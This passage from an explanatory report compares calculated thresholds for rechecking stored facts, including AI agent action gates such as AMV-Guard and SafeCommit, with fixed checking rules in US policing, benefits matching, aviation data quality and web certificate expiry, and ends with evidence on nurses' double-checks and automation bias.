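Claims often fail together, though. Suppose each of 100 supplier accounts has a 2% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more are false is less than one in 10,000. If instead the errors would all come from one bad data import, there is a 2% chance that all 100 are false. The expected number of false accounts is two in both cases, so a calculation based only on expected loss would give the same result for both, even though the second is much more likely to bankrupt the company.

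Checks can share errors too. The two calls before the $200,000 payment helped because their errors were independent. If both had gone to a number the fraudster supplied, the second would have added no evidence. AMV-Guard handles linked claims only approximately, and Wu and colleagues assume in their main model that facts change independently.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An expected-cost rule allows an action with a small chance of a terrible outcome if delaying it would cause large enough losses. An organisation may therefore want to cap the probability of outcomes such as a wrongful arrest or a strike on the wrong building, however large the losses from delay.

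*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes such a limit. The software lists possible situations that would affect whether an action is safe, such as "the firm still owns the account" and "a fraudster changed the number", then discards those that fit the evidence poorly. Akewar and Ranjan set the cut-off using past cases with known answers, so that the true situation stays on the list at least 95% of the time. The software acts only if the action is safe in every remaining situation. An unsafe action can therefore happen only when the true situation is missing from the list, so its probability is at most 5%.

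In a simulator with three to six possible situations per case, acting on the most likely one was unsafe 41.2% of the time. With a 5% limit and up to two checks, Akewar and Ranjan reduced the unsafe rate to 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks. When no checks were allowed, the rate was 2.5%, but the software declined to act in 52.8% of cases.

The guarantee doesn't cover situations the software never lists. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the initial list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The limit also holds only on average, for cases like those used to set it, so it may fail when fraudsters change their methods.

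A single percentage limit also works poorly when harms differ greatly in size. A 5% cap on the chance that the number is false would let the company pay the pump firm $1 million without a call, since that chance is only 2%. A cap of one in 1,000 would require a call, and even a call that found no problem would leave the chance slightly too high, at 1.07 in 1,000, so the company would need a second independent check. Akewar and Ranjan recommend calibrating separately for different kinds of action and levels of severity. They also require irreversible actions to pass the test before they are carried out, while software can first try some reversible ones in a protected copy.

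Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each action has a 5% chance of causing harm, twenty independent actions have a 64% chance of causing harm at least once. An organisation can divide a total risk budget among its actions, for example by allowing 0.05% for each of 100 actions to stay within 5% overall. The total risk stays within the budget even when errors are correlated, as long as each limit holds. Akewar and Ranjan leave open how to guarantee this when an agent keeps adapting its checks and updating its memory between actions.

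AMV-Guard combines the two approaches. It acts only if the expected loss is below a limit and no greater than the cost of declining, and if the chance of a serious loss is at most 5% in the main tests. Expected cost then determines whether a further check is worth making.

### Harms without an agreed price

Few officials would agree on the cost of wrongly stopping a family's benefits, but they can work out what cost a checking threshold implies. Suppose a benefits agency can make a perfect check of an income record for $5, 2% of such records are false, and delaying the decision after finding a false record costs $200. If the agency skips the check on cost grounds, it is valuing a wrongful cut at no more than $450. Officials may find it easier to agree that this figure is too low than to agree on the right one. Legislators can also avoid setting a price by specifying in law when a check is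 required.

The result also depends on whose loss the calculation includes. If the agency counts only its own budget, wrongly stopping a benefit looks like a saving. The pump company should call first for a $5,000 invoice, but a payments manager who bears only a tenth of the loss would count $500 and skip the call.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result, but the consequences of failure differ for the worker and the employer. In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can cause an abrupt switch between doing the task, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any. Some workers then rationally check less than the employer would want, even though they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. This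 result is theoretical, but it is a good reason for the company to set θ and κ itself.

### If the inputs are guesses

The company may not know p or θ accurately, so the thresholds may be less precise than they look. The table shows how they change with p when the other values stay the same.

| Chance the number is false | Perfect check pays above | 95% reliable call pays above | One call is not enough above |
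|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,200 | $3,347 | $736,400 |
| 1% | $700 | $1,768 | $366,400 |
| 2% | $450 | $979 | $181,400 |
| 4% | $325 | $584 | $88,900 |
| 8% | $263 | $387 | $42,650 |

The thresholds move a lot, but the right decision about a particular payment often stays the same. The $40,000 invoice warrants a check in every row, and still would at p = 2% if the true loss were only half the invoice. A $1,000 payment is close enough to the threshold that the guess for p can change the decision, but a mistake there costs little. Calling first wastes about $7 if p is really 1%, and failing to call costs about $16 if it is really 4%.

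Reliability matters more for large payments. At p = 2%, increasing r from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the upper boundary from $85,900 to $945,400. So before making very large payments, the company would benefit from finding out how often its calls give the wrong answer.

New evidence can also move p far outside the range in the table. By December, the April check of the pump firm's number is nearly eight months old, and the chance that the number is false has grown to about 3%. Suppose a buyer is ten times as likely to hear a rumour that the firm is changing banks if the rumour is true than if it is false. Hearing it raises the chance that the number is false to about a quarter, and one call is no longer enough for payments above roughly $11,000. The company should hold the $40,000 or get two independent confirmations.

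The starting figure can also be large. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory search on 892 real facts that had changed at least once, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. The facts were chosen because they had changed, so the 53% doesn't apply to a whole supplier file, but assuming 2% for such facts would be a serious mistake.

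The objection is strongest when software supplies the estimate. In one test by Wang and colleagues, AMV-Guard used the raw confidence scores attached to its memories, and harmful actions went ahead in 65.8% of cases. After they adjusted the scores to match how often similar memories had been wrong, no harmful actions went ahead. Replacing adjusted estimates with unadjusted ones also caused the largest drop in ERRAND's component tests, 13.0 percentage points. A company can start by guessing p, but it should record the result of each check and use the error rate to revise p.

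### Tests of AMV-Guard

The main test of AMV-Guard used ToolSandbox, a simulator of phone tasks such as sending messages and changing settings. In each case, an agent stored facts during one session, and the researchers then either secretly changed the simulated world or left it alone. In some cases, checks were unreliable, contradictory or unavailable. The agent worked from memory until it proposed an action with outside effects, and the gate then determined what happened next. The researchers ran each of the 640 cases three times, with different random check results. For the rates below, Wang and colleagues excluded 40 cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with.

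The evaluation compared AMV-Guard with simpler rules and with two methods adapted from other researchers' work, EnvProbe and CTA. EnvProbe checks beliefs that seem both doubtful and important, while CTA weighs the cost of a check. The "static" method used the same estimates as AMV-Guard but couldn't change its choice of checks after a result came in.

| Method | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action |
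|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
| EnvProbe | 49.00% | 2.018 | 87.00% |
| CTA | 63.61% | 0.123 | 96.89% |
| Static | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than the static method's, and neither method let a harmful action through. Always checking was less safe despite costing more, because the rule didn't account for the uncertainty that remained after an unreliable check.

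AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44.17% of cases, largely because two-thirds of the original proposals were harmful. It let every safe one through, and the approval rate exceeded one-third because the agent sometimes proposed a better action after the gate rejected its first. In another 31.83% of cases the agent ended the task without needing an action, and in 24.00% the gate declined. Because so many of the proposals were harmful, the test is a poor guide to a supplier file in which 2% of the numbers are false, where false alarms would greatly outnumber real catches.

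Another experiment kept the action and evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it let no harmful actions through, compared with 64.2% for a version that ignored the size of the loss. In the medium-loss cases, however, both versions let harmful actions through 64.2% of the time. This kind of gate accepts losses that seem too small to justify the effort of preventing them, so the company must be sure it has not set θ too low.

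With two other language models, the savings on checks were 42.3% and 58.9%. With the second, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of completed tasks fell from 74.79% under the static method to 70.16%.

AMV-Guard performed worse in AppWorld, a simulator of everyday apps, where the researchers transferred only the core decision rule and adjusted its estimates. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% without a gate and 8.42% with the static method. AMV-Guard let through only 70.53% of the safe proposals, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, down from 35.5% without a gate. With only 100 tasks, the differences between AMV-Guard and the static method could easily be due to chance. Both simulators leave out damage to reputation, delayed effects and later harm to other people, so the zero in the first test covers only the harms that the simulator could score.

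## Checking rules already used in policing, benefits, aviation and web security

Police forces, benefits agencies, aviation authorities and the companies that secure the web had rules for rechecking stored facts long before researchers built gates like AMV-Guard. Police and benefits officials must check before certain kinds of action, however small the sum or minor the charge. Aviation rules set the level of care by the class of data, and web security rules set a maximum age for a check. None of these rules involves calculating an expected loss for each case.

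### Confirming a police match before an arrest

The FBI runs the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database in which US police agencies and courts record wanted people, missing people, protection orders and stolen property. Suppose an officer in Ohio stops a driver, and an NCIC search returns an arrest warrant that a Texas sheriff's office entered last year. The result amounts to a claim that the driver is wanted on a warrant that is still in force. The FBI only stores the entry, and the sheriff's office is responsible for it because that office can find the warrant and ask the court about it.

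A match of this kind, called a hit, isn't enough to justify an arrest. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020), the entering agency must first confirm that the driver is the person in the record and that the warrant is still valid. It must also decide whether it wants the driver extradited. The same rule applies before police detain a missing person, seize stolen property or charge someone with violating a protection order. Police need confirmation regardless of how serious the case is, for a stolen boat part as well as a murder warrant.

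The time limit does vary with urgency. The entering agency has ten minutes to respond to an urgent request, for example when the hit is the only reason for holding a suspect. It has an hour for a routine one, such as when the suspect is already in custody on local charges and loses little by waiting another fifty minutes. In the previous section's terms, the deadline depends on κ, the loss from waiting, and not on θ, the loss from a wrongful arrest.

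The one-hour limit doesn't guarantee a full answer within an hour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hit Confirmation Policy*, a template for tribal police agencies, lets an agency answer a routine request with only the time when the information will be available, which can be as late as 9 a.m. on the next normal working day. A question asked on Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday. If the agency that entered the record gives no substantive reply in time, a second request alerts that agency's coordinator for the system, and a third alerts the body that oversees the agency's access to FBI databases.

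Every agency that enters these records must be reachable at all hours, and each record must include instructions for reaching it. The contact details are therefore stored with the claim, as the owner's name is in a good claim record. A small agency can arrange for a local dispatch centre to answer at night, but the template then requires the agency to send the centre updated records every day, or immediately if a court recalls a warrant. Otherwise the night dispatcher might rely on an old copy and confirm a warrant that is no longer valid.

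Agencies must also revalidate their entries periodically, whether or not anyone has had a hit on them. These reviews can remove an invalid warrant before an officer sees it, while hit confirmation catches warrants that have lapsed since the last review.

Some files are exempt from confirmation, including those on gang members, violent people and people on supervised release. These records normally don't give police grounds for an arrest, so an officer who finds one need not contact the agency that entered it. But an outdated entry can cause harm even without an arrest, because an officer who believes a "violent person" entry may approach a driver with a weapon drawn.

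### A recalled warrant in Alabama

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Herring v. United States* (2009) shows what happens when police start a check and don't wait for the answer, although it involved a county database instead of the NCIC. In July 2004, Bennie Dean Herring drove to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. Mark Anderson, an investigator, asked the county's warrant clerk whether there were any warrants for Herring's arrest. She found none, so Anderson had her ask Sharon Morgan, her counterpart in neighbouring Dale County.

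Morgan looked in Dale County's database and found an active warrant. The Coffee County clerk told Anderson and asked Morgan to fax over a copy. Anderson and a deputy followed Herring as he drove away, then stopped and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle.

Meanwhile, Morgan couldn't find the paper warrant. She called a court clerk and learned that the court had recalled it five months earlier. Normally someone at the court would have told Morgan, who would have updated the database, but the database didn't show this recall. She called Coffee County at once. All this took 10 to 15 minutes, and by then Herring had been arrested a few hundred yards from the sheriff's office.

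Morgan's first search could not have revealed the mistake, since it only returned the outdated entry. She discovered it because the officers' side asked for a fax, and to send one she had to check the paper file and then the court. But nobody required the officers to wait for the fax before arresting Herring. Waiting would have risked losing him, since he was driving away, although they could perhaps have kept following him until the answer came.

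Herring asked the courts to exclude the drugs and the gun from his trial. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest had violated his constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, but allowed the evidence by five votes to four. The majority held that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that deterring an isolated piece of careless record-keeping, remote from the arrest, was not worth letting guilty people go free. Courts can still exclude evidence if police misconduct is deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, and in some circumstances if police negligence is recurring or systemic.

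In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that liability for negligence gives people a reason to take more care. The majority didn't dispute this, but thought the benefit too small. The ruling seems a weak way to get records corrected, because it didn't penalize the office that kept the false record and left the arrested person to bear the consequences. The exception for systemic errors may also discourage offices from logging their mistakes carefully, since the log would give a defendant the evidence needed to prove a pattern.

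One case can't show how often confirmation prevents a wrongful arrest. The Department of Justice's two documents set deadlines and duties but give no figures on how many hits are false or how many replies arrive late. If agencies published those figures, other organisations could judge whether a ten-minute telephone check works at this scale.

### Verifying a match before cutting a benefit

Since at least the 1970s, US agencies have compared computer records to find improper payments. In 1977, the federal welfare department compared the government's payroll with its list of welfare recipients. A comparison with bank records can show that a recipient's Social Security number appears on an account, but not whether the recipient is free to spend the money, which might belong to an elderly parent the recipient helps with bills.

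The U.S. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* bars an agency from suspending, ending, reducing or finally denying a person's federal benefit because of such a match until one of its officers or employees has independently verified the information. Where relevant, that officer or employee must confirm how much money is involved, whether the recipient has or had access to it for their own use, and when. This divides the vague claim "the recipient has undeclared money" into questions a caseworker can investigate separately.

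The rule has no minimum sum, so a $10 reduction requires the same verification as the loss of a whole benefit. It covers only adverse actions, so an agency can raise someone's payment based on a match without verifying it. Agencies consider cost only for the programme as a whole. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials, normally needs an analysis showing that the matching is likely to be cost-effective before it approves a matching agreement.

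Congress set no deadline for verification, but the agency can't make the cut until verification is finished. The agency must also notify the recipient of its findings and wait at least 30 days, or longer if the benefit programme has a longer notice period. An agency that believes the delay could threaten public health or safety may skip the notice and the wait, but not the verification. The waiting period gives the recipient, who often knows the facts best, a chance to contest the findings, but it offers weak protection to someone who has moved house or can't understand the letter.

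The Act spreads responsibility more widely than the police rule does. The agency taking the action must verify the match, and the agency that supplied the records must stop supplying them if it has reason to believe the first agency isn't verifying matches. The boards collect information on the accuracy of the records. But the Act doesn't make any individual answer for a particular recipient's income figure, so the figure has no claim owner.

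A later exception lets agencies skip independent verification for data they consider especially reliable. According to the Social Security Administration's *SI 02310.005 Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), the data must be limited to the identity of recipients and the amounts that a federal benefit programme pays them, and the agency's Data Integrity Board must be highly confident that the data is accurate. Matches with the agencies that pay veterans' benefits, railroad pensions and federal employees' pensions meet this test. If the data needs no further work, the Social Security Administration's software records the new amount, produces a notice and adjusts the benefit without a caseworker.

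The threshold formula partly supports this exception. In the earlier benefits example, a 2% chance of error made a check worthwhile for any loss above $450. If only one record in 5,000 is false, that threshold rises to $25,200. But all the records arrive through the same link, so one faulty transfer could make thousands of them wrong overnight, and nobody would look at them before the software changed people's payments. The board's confidence in the data is also a claim that can become outdated.

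Other gaps have little to do with accuracy. The Social Security Administration's instructions exempt matches against two of its own files, on benefits and earnings, from the verification rule. According to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report by the research service that advises Congress, the Act doesn't apply to comparisons staff make by hand, or to federal matches involving non-government parties and their data. A figure from a private company can therefore fall outside the rule even if it is less reliable than a government record.

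Agencies also disagree about what the Act covers. Ortiz reports that the Government Accountability Office, which found this disagreement, partly blamed unclear guidance from the White House budget office. Recipients in similar positions may therefore get different protection depending on which agency pays them. The finding doesn't show how often verification stops a wrongful cut. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, which a later section examines, show how much harm automated decisions can do if officials don't verify the figures behind them.

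### Classes of aviation data

A navigation database might give the coordinates where a runway begins. The surveyor who measured them can't know which aircraft will use them or in what weather, and a crew on final approach can't call the surveyor to confirm them. Aviation rules therefore set in advance how much care each item requires, based on the harm a false value could do.

DASA, Australia's military aviation safety authority, explains that data is *critical* if using a corrupted value would be highly likely to put an aircraft in a life-threatening situation. Data is *essential* if that probability is low but an error would still significantly reduce safety margins. Errors in *routine* data matter less. EUROCONTROL (2014), the European air traffic organisation, lists a class and a required accuracy for each data item.

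| Item | Class | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a flight information region | Routine | 2 km |
| Waypoint on an en-route airway | Essential | 100 m |
| Runway threshold, where the landing area begins | Critical | 1 m |
| Taxiway centre line | Essential | 0.5 m |
| Aircraft parking stand | Routine | 0.5 m |

The position of a parking stand must be twice as accurate as that of a runway threshold, yet its integrity class is only "routine". Accuracy limits the error in the original measurement, while the integrity class determines how sure users can be that nobody has lost or altered the value since. A wrong parking position is a nuisance, but one wrong digit in the position of a runway threshold could cause a crash. Similarly, the price on the pump invoice should be right to the cent, but one wrong digit in the account number could cost the company the whole payment.

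If an item has several uses, the most demanding one determines its class. In the delivery-address example, by contrast, the same stored address needed a check for a valuable parcel but not for routine documents. Aviation rules don't vary the check by use in this way because whoever maintains the data can't see how people will use it.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *Aeronautical Data Quality* (2024) sets different requirements for routine, essential and critical data. Organisations must avoid corrupting routine data while processing it. For essential data, they must ensure that corruption doesn't occur at any stage, and add further safeguards where needed. For critical data, they must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and fully mitigate the effects. Anyone who types an essential or critical value into the UK's data portal must use "double blind entry", in which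 a second entry is made without sight of the first. This can expose typing errors, but not mistakes in the survey that produced the value.

The UK rules also come close to requiring a claim owner. Each section of the national aeronautical publication has an *Authorised Source*, such as an airport operator. The source must nominate a person, identified by role, who is ultimately accountable for providing and maintaining its data. It can hire a surveyor, but it stays accountable for the result. The guidance also advises against giving one person too many responsibilities.

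The recorded history of each value names organisations, not people, and the Authority requires those organisations to keep it for at least five years after the data expires. EUROCONTROL prefers organisation and role names to personal names because the exchanged history shouldn't allow anyone to identify an individual. An airport can satisfy this and still have an accountable person if it keeps its own record of who holds each role.

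The Authorised Source must monitor essential and critical survey data for changes at least once a year, and order a new survey if it finds any. If it can't confirm that a value still meets the requirements, it must change its declaration, and the national publication then lists that value as non-compliant. The value stays in use, so users are protected only if they consult the list. This is much less strict than holding a payment, but removing every overdue value could close a runway over a missed paperwork deadline.

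Normal changes follow a publication schedule with cut-off dates. If the Authorised Source finds an error in published essential or critical data, it must immediately notify all users through a NOTAM, a short notice to pilots and other aviation staff, and then correct the publication as soon as possible. Neither the data-quality rules nor the approval process may delay an urgent safety notice. If a runway has just become unsafe, for example, a delayed warning could be disastrous, whereas a false alarm would usually only divert some flights.

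Some aviation data goes out of date at a predictable rate. Compass directions shift as the Earth's magnetic field changes, so scientists usually publish a new model of the field every five years. NATS, which runs the UK's aeronautical information service, then updates its stored values and works through the features that depend on them, such as runway directions and holding patterns. It takes each value from the middle of the five-year period to keep the error smaller at either end. Bank account details, by contrast, go from correct to completely wrong on the day they change.

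EUROCONTROL's list supported EU Regulation 73/2010, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/469* (2020) has since repealed. The replacement rules have applied since 27 January 2022 and are mainly in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). The February 2026 version of that regulation extends data-quality duties to the organisations that originate the data, and requires staff to be trained, competent and authorised.

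The UK Government's *Aviation Safety (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2021* (2021) revoked the UK's copy of the old regulation on the same date. The UK now has its own version of Regulation 2017/373 and a separate regulation for aerodromes. The accuracy figures in the table illustrate how the classes work, and an airport should take its figures from the catalogue now in force.

The Civil Aviation Authority considers the UK's information service fully compliant with the data requirements. This is evidence that the service follows the procedures, but it doesn't show how often false values reach a cockpit, or how much the additional safeguards for critical data reduce that frequency.

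### Expiry dates for web certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a digital document that links the site's encryption key to its domain name. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates, must first check that the applicant controls the domain, and it is responsible for that check. If the domain later passes to someone else, the check is out of date, but the previous holder may still have a working certificate and could use it to impersonate the new holder's site.

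The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, limits both how long a certificate lasts and how long an authority may reuse an earlier check of the domain. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces both limits in steps. An authority can issue a certificate on the last day that it may reuse a check, so by the time the certificate expires, the check can be as old as the two limits combined.

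| Period | Days an authority may reuse a domain check | Longest certificate, in days | Oldest possible check behind a working certificate, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| Since March 2026 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| From March 2027 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| From March 2029 | 10 | 47 | 57 |

The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and becomes more likely to be wrong as time passes. Shorter periods also limit the damage from mistakes in an authority's original check. And if researchers discover a weakness in an encryption method, sites can move to a new one sooner.

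Certificate authorities can already revoke a certificate early, and in some cases must do so within 24 hours. The ballot's proposers considered this too unreliable. Somebody has to notice the problem, the authority has to act, and the browser has to get the revocation status, often from another server that may be slow or unavailable. An expiry date avoids these steps because it is in the certificate and the browser can enforce it alone. The pump firm's claim record needs an expiry date for the same reason.

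The usual objection to shorter periods is that they create more work. A certificate that lasts 47 days must be renewed about eight times a year, and under the 10-day limit nearly every renewal will need a new domain check. Suppose a hospital has 500 certificates and an engineer spends 20 minutes renewing each one by hand. The work would grow from about 150 hours a year under the old limits to about 1,300. If the engineer misses a renewal, browsers will warn visitors away from the site even though its owner has not changed.

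The sensible response is to automate renewal, and the ballot's proposers expect more organisations to do so. That is harder for older equipment whose software can't request or install a certificate by itself. The proposers gave no estimate of the total cost. They wrote that it was impossible to identify every effect in advance, and chose a schedule of several years partly so that the Forum could revise it. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. The four browser makers that voted, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, all supported the ballot.

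For other claims, such as the name of the organisation behind a website, the Forum's ballot reduces the reuse period only from 825 days to 398. The age limit therefore depends on the kind of claim but not on what is at stake when someone relies on it, so a hobbyist's blog and a bank have to renew at the same intervals.

The Forum's own guidelines for Extended Validation certificates, which involve more checks on the organisation, also still gave 398 days as the limit after the general limit had fallen to 200. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) replaced the copied figure with a reference to the general rules, so the next reduction will apply without another edit. A company can do the same with account numbers by having each payment program read the claim record instead of keeping its own copy.

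It is too early to measure the effect of the new schedule because its first step began only in March 2026. The maximum age of a check has fallen, but the benefit depends on how many domains change hands while an old certificate still works, and how many previous holders misuse it.

### Fixed triggers compared with a calculated threshold

A rule that requires a check before every action of a certain type can waste a lot of effort when the stakes vary. Suppose the pump company pays 1,000 different suppliers in a month, of which 900 receive $200 each, 90 receive $5,000 each and ten receive $40,000 each. The table uses the costs from the previous section, with a 2% chance that each account number is false and a $5 call that is right 95% of the time.

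| Rule | Calls | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | $20,600 |
| Call before every payment | 1,000 | $19,630 |
| Call before payments above $979 | 100 | $6,310 |

Calling about every payment is hardly better than never calling, because the calls and false alarms on small payments use up nearly everything the company saves on large ones. This objection to checking every time is much weaker for arrests. Even a brief wrongful arrest is a serious harm, and a confirmation takes a few minutes of two agencies' time, so a calculation that counted the harm to the person arrested would probably still require a check almost every time.

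A fixed rule that a clerk must call before every payment also protects against bad estimates, because the clerk calls whatever the company believes. If the company wrongly believed that only one account number in 10,000 was false, its threshold for calling would be $50,200 even if a call caught every false number, and it would pay the $40,000 invoice without one. That payment has an expected loss of $800 at the true rate of 2%.

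The same is true when an organisation such as a benefits agency leaves other people's losses out of its calculation. A law requiring verification before every cut removes that choice. A court or auditor can enforce the law by asking whether an employee verified the match, without debating the value of θ. The law's exceptions matter because an agency that wants to avoid checking will look for one that fits.

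Setting checks by class of data suits facts that many unknown people will use. It also directs effort to the points where someone creates, copies or retypes a value, which a threshold applied just before an action can't do. But a class doesn't reflect the stakes of a particular use. If the pump company labelled every supplier's account number critical, it would take as much care over the number of a caterer it pays $90 a year as over the pump firm's.

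An age limit is the easiest trigger for software to enforce because it needs only a date, but one limit can't suit both large and small losses. If 5% of suppliers change accounts each year, the chance that an account number has changed within 30 days of a perfect check is about 0.4%. For a $40,000 payment, that is an expected loss of $164, which easily justifies a new call. For a $30 invoice, the expected loss is 12 cents. An age limit also doesn't respond to news, so the rumour that the pump firm is changing banks wouldn't bring the next call forward.

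The best age limit depends heavily on the cost of a check. When the chance of a change is small, the shelf life in the previous section is approximately c/(λ(θ − κ)), so cutting the cost of a check by 99% shortens the shelf life by about 99%. For a $1,000 loss, replacing the $5 call with an equally reliable automatic check costing five cents would shorten it from 46 days to about 11 hours. This helps explain why a 10-day limit is plausible for domain checks, which software can do, but would be a poor choice for telephone calls to suppliers.

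The company can combine triggers. It could require a call before the first payment to any new or changed account, whatever the sum, and refuse to rely on any check more than a year old. The calculated threshold could then add further checks but never remove these. If 20 suppliers change accounts in a month, the compulsory calls would cost $100, plus about $200 for false alarms. If a fraudster redirected the pump firm's payments and split a $10,000 invoice into twenty parts, the company would still have to call before paying the first $500.

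## What counts as a check and how well checks work

The threshold formula includes a reliability, r, for every check, and the examples so far have assumed 95% for a telephone call. A real call may be much less reliable. Suppose an invoice from the pump firm gives a new bank account, and a clerk rings the number at the top of the invoice to ask whether the change is genuine. If a thief wrote the invoice, the thief answers the call, and the clerk records "confirmed by telephone". The claim record then looks the same as it would after a proper call.

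### Four properties of a real check

A step counts as a check of a stored claim only if it has all four of these properties.

1. It uses evidence independent of the stored record and of whoever supplied the doubtful value.
2. The evidence is current.
3. It tests the exact claim that the action relies on.
4. It could come out negative, so if the claim were false, the step would have a fair chance of showing it.

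| What the clerk does | Independent | Current | Exact claim | Could come out negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings the number on the suspect invoice | No | Yes | Yes | No, a thief will say yes |
| Compares the payment system's copy with the supplier file | No | No | Yes | Only if the copying went wrong |
| Rereads the form the finance director signed in 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | Only if someone mistyped it |
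| Rings the number in the 2020 contract and asks if the firm sent an invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rings the same number and asks which account to pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check in the fourth row fails because a thief can intercept a genuine invoice and change only the account number. The firm would still truthfully say that it had sent an invoice.

In the earlier calculation, 20 of the 1,000 payments would go to a false account. If a thief had also supplied the telephone number on all 20 of those invoices, calls to the invoice numbers would confirm all 20 false accounts, along with 931 of the 980 genuine ones. The chance that a confirmed account is false would then be 20 in 951, or 2.1%, slightly higher than the 2% chance before the call. Calling numbers the company already held would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

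Even a telephone number already on file needs some care, because a thief who asks the company to change the account may ask it to change the number too. The clerk should use a number that was on file before the request. In Baltimore, the fraudster supplied all the documents, and the only outside evidence came from the bank's comparison of names. The Alabama warrant clerk also found the mistake by looking outside the database.

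### Independent and primed double-checks

Hospitals offer some of the best measurements of how people check each other's work. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these doses, hospital policy required an *independent* check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, they did a *primed* check, in which one nurse gives the other some of the details in advance.

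These double-checks, nearly all of them primed, made no measurable difference to the error rate. Observers recorded about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. There were too few independent checks to judge whether they work. When double-checking was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with it and 37 without. Nurses may have known which doses needed a second check, but because they chose which ones to check, other differences could explain the result.

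*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, illustrates priming with a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" A clerk makes the same mistake by asking the pump firm, "Your account still ends in 4471, doesn't it?" Asking "Which account should we pay?" takes no longer, and the firm may give a different number. The company's software could hide the stored number until the clerk types in the one the firm gave, much like the double blind entry used for UK aviation data.

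Independent checks seem to help. In a randomised simulation with results published in 2026, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors. Pairs caught 77.7%, less than the roughly 89% expected if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated.

Part of the shortfall may come from people checking less carefully when they know a colleague will check too. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, and pairing didn't significantly help them overall. Pairing raised the share of errors that experienced nurses caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. So a company shouldn't assume that two signatures, or even two separate checks, square the chance of a miss.

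The wider evidence on double checking is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only thirteen studies, ten of them observational. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that high-quality evidence of better patient outcomes is still lacking. ISMP is more optimistic and cites studies in which independent checks detected up to 95% of errors, but detection rates in the studies it lists range from 15% to 100%.

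Much of that range probably depends on what the second person is told to look for and the kind of error. In one simulation that ISMP lists, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that had no specific item for checking the patient's identity, and 80% with one that did. The improved checklist also asked them to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but that general reminder didn't help them catch any of the 30 errors of clinical judgement. An instruction as general as "verify the supplier" is likely to work about as badly.

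ISMP also separates one person's slips, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by shared conditions, such as a badly designed label. A second person seldom repeats the slip but can easily misread the label too. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double-checking caught none of the 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines that it could still have caught. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

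A log that records only signatures shows none of this. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes hospital staff using primed checks to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. When asked about repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose, one nurse said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A clerk who has confirmed the same account number every month for six years will be tempted to reason the same way.

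### Trusting the computer's answer

Software can prime people too. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. It led participants in the flight simulation described earlier to miss problems and to follow instructions they should not have followed. In accounts payable, the corresponding mistakes are examining only the invoices the agent flags and releasing a payment because the screen shows a green tick.

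At the Sydney hospital, nurses' odds of doing a required double-check were 28% lower with the electronic medication system than with paper charts. Nurses may have trusted the electronic system too much, but the figures don't establish this as the reason.

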